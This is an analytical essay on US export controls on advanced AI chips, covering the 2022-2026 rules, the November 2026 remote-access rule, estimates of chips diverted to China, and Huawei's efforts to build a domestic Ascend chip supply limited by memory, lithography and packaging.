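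Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, and many of the companies that buy them are neither American nor Chinese. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how one government can still control such a trade. Economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs because everyone gains from using the same ones. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples was SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments.

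The hubs of the AI chip supply chain are chip design and chipmaking tools. Nvidia and AMD are American, and the Taiwanese factories depend on American software and machines. Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology. In October 2022, it extended this authority to foreign-made advanced computing items, according to Converge Digest's *Summary of New US Multilateral Controls*. A company that ships a Taiwanese-made chip from Singapore to Shanghai may therefore need permission from the US government.

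Farrell and Newman also expected the targets to react. A threatened state may leave the network, help to build another, or use a hub of its own against the stronger state.

### From the first limits to the H200

The rule of 7 October 2022 stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. It also required licences for goods going into Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories. The think tank CSIS summed up the aim in the title of its 2022 paper, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

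BIS defined a restricted chip by two numbers. One is now called total processing performance, or TPP: trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The other was the speed of the links between chips. A chip needed a licence only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its links could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but the same processing performance as the chips they replaced. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises the first rule for relying too much on link speed and for underestimating how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

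In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, as did some smaller chips with high performance per square millimetre. The requirement also applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A companion rule extended the limits on chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

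Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP just below the 2,400 threshold at which a lower tier of restrictions began. The chip computed slowly but had fast memory, which made it more useful for running models than for training them.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed, GB per second | Licence for China under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | yes | yes |
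| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | no | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | no | yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | no | no |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | yes | yes |

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies and other organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign buyers that need special licences. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, BIS gave exemptions to Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, as a reward for adopting similar controls.

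The AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious of the controls, was issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It sorted the world's countries into tiers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception that allowed chip exports to 18 allies and partners, while countries under arms embargoes remained barred. The standard quota for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, although trusted data-centre operators could get separate permission to exceed it.

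After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters had to work out which parts still mattered.

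Policy on sales to China changed direction twice. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the H20 to China, and by August it had agreed to grant them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips as powerful as the H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply and that the Chinese orders won't take factory capacity from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments of a product to China also can't exceed half of its shipments to American customers. The government raised tariffs on the same class of chips at the same time, and chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing.

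The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that this policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and so helps it develop better frontier models. EconoTimes has reported that American records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China. Their combined computing power would equal that of about 879,000 H100s if they were all H200s, but only about 130,000 if they were all H20s. An approval also doesn't mean the customer received the chips.

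### The rule of 19 November 2026

None of these rules stopped a Chinese company from renting chips it could not buy. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When the October 2023 rules came out, the think tank CNAS (2023) listed cloud access among the unresolved problems. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS directly regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled chips, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

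The new rule works through the chips instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. As an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment.

A supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre in any foreign country will use them to give "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Group D:5 contains more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS will judge applications case by case.

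"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

With cooling and other equipment, 760 H100s draw about a megawatt, which is tiny for an AI data centre. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would take about seven and a half months to complete a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 136 years to complete the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of a 2026 frontier model. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power for experiments and small models, but far too little to train a frontier model.

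Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS will count data centres as one if they share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole, so the limit also covers a cluster divided between buildings. The owner of chips already abroad needs a licence to start serving Chinese customers above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export. Systems that choose which products or posts to show people are exempt, which matters to companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

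Suppliers had until 21 December 2026 to finish qualifying shipments already on their way, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal are contestable.

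A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. This requirement excludes companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, provided that the supplier reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exclusion applies only to this country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a data-centre licence to rent a thousand H100s to a Chinese developer.

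The licences use what Farrell and Newman call a chokepoint, and the reports add what they call a panopticon. Data-centre operators must also investigate who owns or controls their customers, so BIS will be able to learn much more about who uses American chips abroad.

The rule makes it harder for companies in the restricted countries to get their own advanced chips made in foreign factories. It also finally removes the Diffusion Rule, which set quotas for well over a hundred countries that were neither close US allies nor restricted. The November rule names five such countries and lets BIS add more. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

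### An advantage for American hyperscalers

Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud company each want 10,000 chips for data centres in Johor. Microsoft's supplier can send the chips and report the sale. The Malaysian company's supplier must apply for a licence and wait, without knowing whether BIS will grant it. Chips lose value quickly and customers can go elsewhere, so the delay costs the Malaysian company money even if BIS grants the licence. A small company must also spread its legal costs over fewer sales.

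Smaller American cloud companies also qualify for the exclusion, so the rule favours American buyers in general. But the hyperscalers are best placed to use the exclusion because they have more money and already operate around the world.

American companies have room to grow in Southeast Asia because landlords own most of the data centres there and lease space to tenants, who install the chips. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, finds that companies built only 16 per cent of the region's data centres for their own use, compared with 48 per cent of capacity in the United States. She estimates that 32 per cent of the working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63 per cent. If American companies took over all the space in the lower estimate,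 they would gain about a third of the four countries' capacity.

They could not keep the Chinese tenants as customers without licences. But demand from elsewhere is strong, as Anthropic's purchases of short-term compute showed. Malaysian landlords might lose little if an American tenant replaced a Chinese one. A Malaysian company that wanted to own chips and sell computing power would lose more, and Malaysia would depend on American companies for computing capacity within its borders.

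No data yet show this happening. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled by 5 December, but a cancelled project doesn't necessarily become an American one. Garcia Herrero lists the hyperscalers' take-up of empty space as something still to watch. The rule may also hurt American investors by lowering the sale price of four of the region's ten largest operators, which US private equity firms own and are considering selling.

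On 20 November President Trump promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centres in other countries, "because China will take all of them". According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), he gave no details and had not briefed his officials. If he meant it literally, the penalties would also apply to the American buyers whom the rule exempts.

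The exclusion gives American companies a legal advantage, and the hyperscalers will probably gain most from it. The same rule can both divide the market by nationality and concentrate the open part among fewer companies.

### Keeping compute scarce for China

Supporters want the controls to preserve an American lead. CNAS said their purpose was "to maintain as large a lead as possible over China". John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

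China's small share of the world's compute, about 10 per cent since 2022, is the main evidence that the controls work. There is no good yearly series of China's share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put it at about 15 per cent in early 2025, but that partial survey used a different method, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that China's share fell.

The American share of new compute offers a better clue. It was 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 per cent for the whole period since 2022, which left 22 per cent for everyone else instead of 28. If China's part of the remainder stayed the same, its share of new compute fell to

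10% × 22/28 ≈ 8%.

Even then, China's supply of compute would have grown fast. With worldwide additions growing 2.5-fold a year, China would still have added twice as much compute as the year before if its share of those additions had fallen from 10 to 8 per cent.

The controls explain at most part of the gap in compute between China and the United States. China has received about 14 per cent as much compute as the United States since 2022, and Rhodium Group puts Chinese investment in AI infrastructure at 15 to 20 per cent of the American level, so lower spending could explain nearly all of the difference. But Chinese companies might have invested more if they could have bought the chips they wanted. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

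The controls have had a smaller effect on models than on chips. In November, a group of senators cited estimates that China's frontier capabilities were six to nine months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind in Raschka's comparison. The controls have therefore not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier, although the gap might have closed completely without them.

The November rule could add a few months. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that compute rented abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent in 2027. Two-thirds of the rented part is in Southeast Asia. If Chinese developers lost all of it and kept the other 77 per cent, better methods would make up for the loss when

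2.5^t = 1/0.77, so t ≈ 0.29 years, or about three and a half months.

This uses Moonshot's figure that its models became 2.5 times as efficient in a year. A loss of 32 per cent would mean a delay of about five months. The true effect could be larger, because the rented chips include some of the best that Chinese companies can use for training. It could also be smaller, because BIS may grant licences.

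### How many restricted chips reached China

Critics argue that the controls leak. Epoch AI estimated in April that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally through 2025. Its median estimate was 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute.

Researchers cannot count hidden shipments directly, so they infer them from incomplete records. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of an H100. For *AI Chip Owners*, a related dataset on legal ownership, Epoch AI gives each uncertain quantity a range of possible values, runs a simulation many times and reports the middle 90 per cent of the results. The high end of the diversion estimate is about 2.4 times the median, and the low end is the median divided by 2.3. A range like this is typical when an estimate multiplies several uncertain quantities.

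The range matters a great deal for policy. If 660,000 is a third of China's total, the rest comes to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Holding that fixed, diverted chips could make up

0.29 ÷ (0.29 + 1.32) ≈ 18%

1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 1.32) ≈ 55%

of the total. At the low end the controls leak but mostly hold, and at the high end China got more compute from diverted chips than from all other sources.

Two other estimates help a little. The mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese trade records is worth about $3.2 billion. At an assumed $35,000 per H100, including its share of the server, that would buy about 90,000 H100-equivalents. This is well below even the low estimate, but the trade mismatch covers only one route and two years. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China. If an H100 and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts,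 that is equivalent to at least a million H100s, in the upper part of Epoch AI's range. Part of the difference may be chips that arrived in 2026.

Diverted and rented chips together may have provided about half of the compute available to Chinese developers. If 77 per cent of that compute was inside China, and a third of the compute inside China came from diverted chips, then diversion accounted for about 26 per cent of the total and foreign rental for another 23 per cent. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different years and researchers. It suggests that closing the rental market would leave a similar amount of diverted compute untouched, and that enforcing the existing limits could matter as much as the new rule.

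### Substitutes and partners

When controls leak, Chinese developers keep using American chips, but other critics worry that effective controls will create a Chinese industry to replace those chips. Rhodium Group's *All In* warned of the October 2023 rules that Washington was "wagering that time and innovation are on its side" while China worked faster to replace American technology. A month before those rules, Huawei had released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, made in China with a more advanced process than the controls were meant to allow. The phone showed that Chinese factories could exceed that limit, but not that they could make AI chips as good or as cheap as Nvidia's.

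The United States has tried to reduce demand for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in two ways. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using the chips could break American law, and in January 2026 it let Chinese companies apply for H200s, which gives them less reason to buy from Huawei. But each H200 sold to China also makes frontier compute less scarce there, so selling chips to weaken demand for Huawei's conflicts with controlling them to limit China's compute.

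The costs to partners are easier to see. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) expect tighter scrutiny to slow the industry. Southeast Asian banks have made about $15 billion, or 31 per cent, of the region's $48 billion of syndicated data-centre loans since 2023. These banks and the data-centre landlords broke no American rule when they invested, because renting chips to Chinese companies was generally legal at the time.

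China has called the controls "economic coercion". It also controls a hub in the supply chain, because chipmakers everywhere need its rare earths. The trade truce between China and the United States ends on 10 January 2027, five weeks before data centres must have their licences. Garcia Herrero expects the future of the November rule to depend on the two countries' trade talks.

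## Huawei and China's attempt at a second chip supply

Chinese developers would no longer need restricted American chips if China could make good ones itself. Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company, has come closest with its Ascend chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia would make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output of compute is therefore

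0.88 ÷ 23 ≈ 3.8%

of Nvidia's, and even the extremes of Epoch AI's range put it no higher than 6 per cent. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, made a separate estimate of 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027.

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factories. It buys dies and packaging from Taiwan and memory mostly from South Korea, and its suppliers depend on Dutch machines. A country that leaves this supply chain has to replace all these suppliers, and the scarcest part limits how many chips it can finish.

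### Lithography and fabrication

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker and Huawei's main supplier of dies, uses older machines that use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres instead of 13.5. It can still print fine features by splitting a pattern across several exposures, but the exposures must line up almost perfectly, and each one takes machine time and adds a chance of error. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

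SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The Taiwanese company TSMC fits 224 million with the process it uses to make dies for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Both companies will improve, but Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep about a twofold lead until 2030.

Huawei could make up for low density with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random, the share of dies without one is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip of which 70 per cent work, which implies that D is about 0.0026. At that rate,

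665 mm²: e^(−0.0026 × 665) ≈ 18%

400 mm²: e^(−0.0026 × 400) ≈ 35%.

These are roughly the die sizes of Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. Each chip has two logic dies. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, which Huawei obtained through a front company, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Smaller dies probably let SMIC deliver far more working chips, though each chip has less silicon. The 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, at 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit arithmetic.

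### Memory

Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make essentially all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before the American restrictions of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only just begun to produce HBM in quantity.

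Epoch AI worked out Huawei's output for the year from the memory it could get:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16 per cent of the chips use Chinese HBM. The estimate for smuggled memory is speculative, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

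The 950PR's slower memory limits what it can do well. A model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, rereading its parameters from memory at each step. If each step requires reading 100 gigabytes, the 950PR can complete 16 steps a second, the 950DT 40 and the B300 80. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for processing prompts and reserves its HBM for the 950DT.

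### Packaging

TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins logic dies to HBM. China is better placed in packaging than in lithography, because foreign chip companies have sent it ordinary packaging work for decades and firms such as JCET and Tongfu have built skill and scale. Most of the speed Huawei hopes to gain by 2028 has to come from putting more or larger dies in each package. But a package with more parts has more ways to fail, and each failure wastes more good silicon.

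Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Copper pads join the dies directly, with far more connections than solder allows, and some signals travel a short distance up or down instead of across the chip. Most of the bonding tools fall outside American export controls. Huawei reports that its first LogicFolding phone chip, in 2026, has 54 per cent more transistors per unit of area and uses 41 per cent less power.

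An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip. At the same defect rate, about half of all pairs of phone dies would work, but only about 1 per cent of pairs of 800 mm² dies. AI chips also give off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps ten for a phone chip. Huawei plans no folded Ascend chip before 2030, whereas Nvidia expects to stack denser dies in 2028.

### Networking and software

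China is most competitive in networking. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix does the same for 384 chips, though with slower links. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported that customers had installed more than 1,000 "supernodes", as Huawei calls such systems, built with 910C chips.

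Much bigger systems need a compromise, so in Huawei's design for 8,192 chips, neighbouring chips have fast links but distant ones share routes that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published figures showing how much this slows real workloads. It has also increased the size of its systems more gradually than it planned. In 2025 it announced supernodes of 8,192 chips for late 2026 and 15,488 for late 2027, but the state news agency Xinhua reported in September 2026 that the next generation would hold up to 4,096, compared with 1,024 in the current one.

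Frontier developers have used Nvidia's software, CUDA, for years, finding faults and helping Nvidia fix them. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference, not training, according to TechNode (2026).

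Huawei is gaining users. 黄 (2026), in *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出*, reported that CANN had 5,200 active developers a month and that more than 40 models had been trained on Ascend chips from the start. Chinese developers short of Nvidia chips have a strong reason to improve CANN and don't need an export licence to work on it, so the software gap could close faster than the one in lithography.

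### More chips and more power

A cluster's useful output is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed it actually achieves. Huawei can therefore compensate for slow chips by linking more of them. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100 and a B300 about 2.5 times:

384 × 0.76 ≈ 292 H100-equivalents

72 × 2.5 = 180 H100-equivalents.

One CloudMatrix has about 60 per cent more computing power than one Nvidia rack, but needs more than five times as many chips.

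Better networking can also raise the share of time that chips spend on useful work. 黄 reports Huawei's claim that communication takes over 40 per cent of training time in clusters of ordinary eight-chip servers. In Huawei's simulation, supernodes of about 4,000 chips raised the useful output of a 100,000-chip cluster 2.75-fold. But removing a 40 per cent delay would raise output only 1.67-fold (1/0.6). Communication would have to take at least 64 per cent of the time to explain the whole gain. The simulation is also weak evidence because Huawei sells the supernodes.

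Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how far this approach has got. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images, since the heat a building can shed limits how many chips it can run. Blurred fans and water vapour showed which buildings were operating. They then inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's sales, allowing four months for installation.

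Three buildings at Horinger hold an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent in total to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another data centre in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, is larger, at 123,000 H100-equivalents.

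Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power available to its computing equipment at 170 megawatts:

170 MW ÷ 81,000 ≈ 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent.

The ten-gigawatt cluster of Nvidia chips described earlier would need about 0.8 kW, so Horinger uses roughly two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing power. China could probably afford that, because it has abundant energy in places like Inner Mongolia. A copy of Colossus 2 built to Horinger's design would need

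14 × 170 MW ≈ 2.4 GW

14 × 113,000 chips ≈ 1.6 million chips.

China could make up for inefficient chips by supplying 2.4 gigawatts of power, but it would still need 1.6 million chips, slightly more than all the 910Bs and 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026.

Even so, Horinger is big enough for large training runs. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, its chips would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is about a fifth of the informal estimate for a 2026 frontier model, but over four times the higher of the two estimates for pretraining Kimi K3. DeepSeek's experience suggests that sustaining such a run on Ascend chips would be the difficult part.

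### Why Huawei's share could fall to 1 per cent

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 if the company has to rely on Chinese HBM. The figure of just under 4 per cent for 2026 includes chips with foreign HBM and chips with slower memory. The 2028 estimate excludes both, so the lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese production is shrinking.

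For chips that use only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI splits the gap into how much more usable HBM Nvidia has and how much more compute Nvidia gets from each gigabyte.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Combined advantage | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 0.5% | 1% |

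On this basis Huawei's share doubles. Its output reaches nearly a million H100-equivalents in 2028, a little more than it makes from all sources in 2026. Huawei would more or less replace its foreign memory in those two years, but Nvidia's output would grow to almost a hundred million H100-equivalents by 2028.

The estimate of 1 per cent is probably low as a forecast, because half of Huawei's chips in 2026 already use no HBM and it could make more of these. Huawei could also smuggle in more HBM. Epoch AI calculated that Huawei's share would rise to about 11 per cent if it had ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM in 2028, but the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most about a fifth of what Nvidia might make in 2028.

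### Huawei's plans and its optimists

Huawei has since brought its plans forward. *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！新款AI芯片将提前9个月推出* (董, 2026) reported that the Ascend 960DT would come out in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, followed by the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei is aiming for a sevenfold gain in speed over two generations under the new schedule. Part of the gain comes from calculating with fewer bits per number, which doesn't require a better factory. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to be about four years behind Nvidia in 2030, because Nvidia is improving in the same ways.

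Others are more hopeful. In 2025, Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported a Huawei executive's view that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American limits. *Escape Velocity*, a report by the consultancy Futurum, expects China to make HBM4, the generation Nvidia is now adopting, by 2028, and to become self-sufficient in AI chips in 2027 or 2028. It notes that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew nearly 14-fold in nine quarters. Yet Futurum agrees that SMIC can't go much further without extreme ultraviolet machines. A company can also master a new type of memory long before it can make enough of it, so the volume of HBM that CXMT makes in 2027 will be a better test of these forecasts than Huawei's next chip launch.

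Huawei admits that it can't meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). It has also put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The second supply therefore serves only China for now, and a Malaysian company that can't get an American licence can't simply turn to Huawei.

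China has other chip designers besides Huawei. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports test results from Iluvatar CoreX in which its new chip beat the H200 on some measures. Iluvatar's rivals, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, are also increasing production, and Epoch AI expects them to take a growing share of China's scarce high-bandwidth memory. Until the memory supply grows, more designers will add competition but not many more chips.

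### Steering buyers to domestic chips

Most Chinese developers would still buy Nvidia's chips if they could choose freely, because an H200 does about twice as much arithmetic as an Ascend 950 and runs software that engineers already know. Beijing has responded by restricting the use of foreign chips. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only domestic AI chips, and that those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign ones.

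Washington allowed H200 sales to China in January 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) described shipments held up by regulatory uncertainty while Beijing promoted Chinese hardware. It cited a *Financial Times* report that Huawei expected $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and was on course for the largest share of the Chinese market.

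This policy immediately leaves Chinese developers with less compute, because Huawei already sells every chip it can make and has no extra Ascend to replace an H200 that is kept out. Over time, guaranteed customers make it easier to finance new factories, and developers who have to use CANN will find and fix its faults. Beijing is in effect asking its AI companies to give up compute now to build a chip industry that may not make up for the loss until the 2030s.

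### Concentration layer by layer

China would have an easier task if each part of the chain had many suppliers. The working paper of August 2026 in which Akimitsu calculated the HHI figures given earlier, for model use and parts of the hardware chain, also covers cloud services and chip-design software:

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one developer) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
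| Cloud services | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

Concentration rises steadily from AI models to chipmaking machines. Akimitsu concludes that competition authorities mostly study the least concentrated layers, models and cloud services. They could do little about the more concentrated layers anyway, because an American merger ruling cannot create a competitor to ASML.

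The index still understates China's problem because American rules restrict all three memory suppliers, so Chinese buyers gain little from competition among them.

Akimitsu also applied the index to the developers of frontier models, based on how many models each had released. The index for individual firms was only about 490 in 2025, the value it would have if about 20 developers had each released the same number of models. The index for developers grouped by nationality rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026.

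The latest figure rests on very little data. Akimitsu's sample for 2026 runs only to July and has 23 models. An index of 5,539 means that one country had 16 of them, a second had 6 and a third had 1:

(16² + 6² + 1²) ÷ 23² × 10,000 = 5,539.

Moving a single model from the first country to the second would lower the index by about 340 points. The 2025 index is more reliable because it covers 164 models. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American organisations 68, which gives an index of at least 4,040. The rise since 2023 is therefore real, but the jump in 2026 may not last.

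A bigger problem is that a count weights every model equally. Suppose one country releases two models that each took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and another releases eight that each took 10²⁵. The second country has 80 per cent of the models, which gives an index of 6,800. The first has 96 per cent of the training compute, which gives an index of about 9,260. Both measures show high concentration, but the leading country differs.

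The real data have the same problem. China led by number of models in 2025, but the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute since 2022. The earlier revenue estimates for eight leading companies put American developers at about $105 billion a year and Chinese developers at $11 billion, which gives a national concentration index of about 8,300. Akimitsu's count is good evidence that many organisations can make a capable model, but it doesn't show how many could pay to make the next one.

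### What each side can withhold

China is also a dominant supplier of raw materials. Akimitsu finds that it produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in power electronics and in the lasers of optical links, which gives gallium production an HHI of 9,804. China also dominates rare earths and processes 93 per cent of the world's graphite. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024, and gallium prices outside China rose sharply. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

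The price of gallium hardly matters to chipmakers. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a device, even a tenfold rise in its price would add only 0.9 per cent to that cost. Running out of gallium, however, could stop production. China's power therefore comes from its ability to refuse to sell gallium, much as Washington's comes from its ability to block sales of chips.

China has already used this power to get chips. In 2025 it cut off exports of rare earths and magnets to the United States. According to SemiAnalysis, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Nvidia had to resume sales to China to get the shipments restarted. But Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the American economy.

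A ban on a mineral can take effect sooner than a ban on lithography machines. A lithography ban does little to a country's existing factories but holds back every later generation of chips. A mineral ban can stop factories as soon as their stocks run out, though it also gives other countries a reason to produce the mineral themselves.

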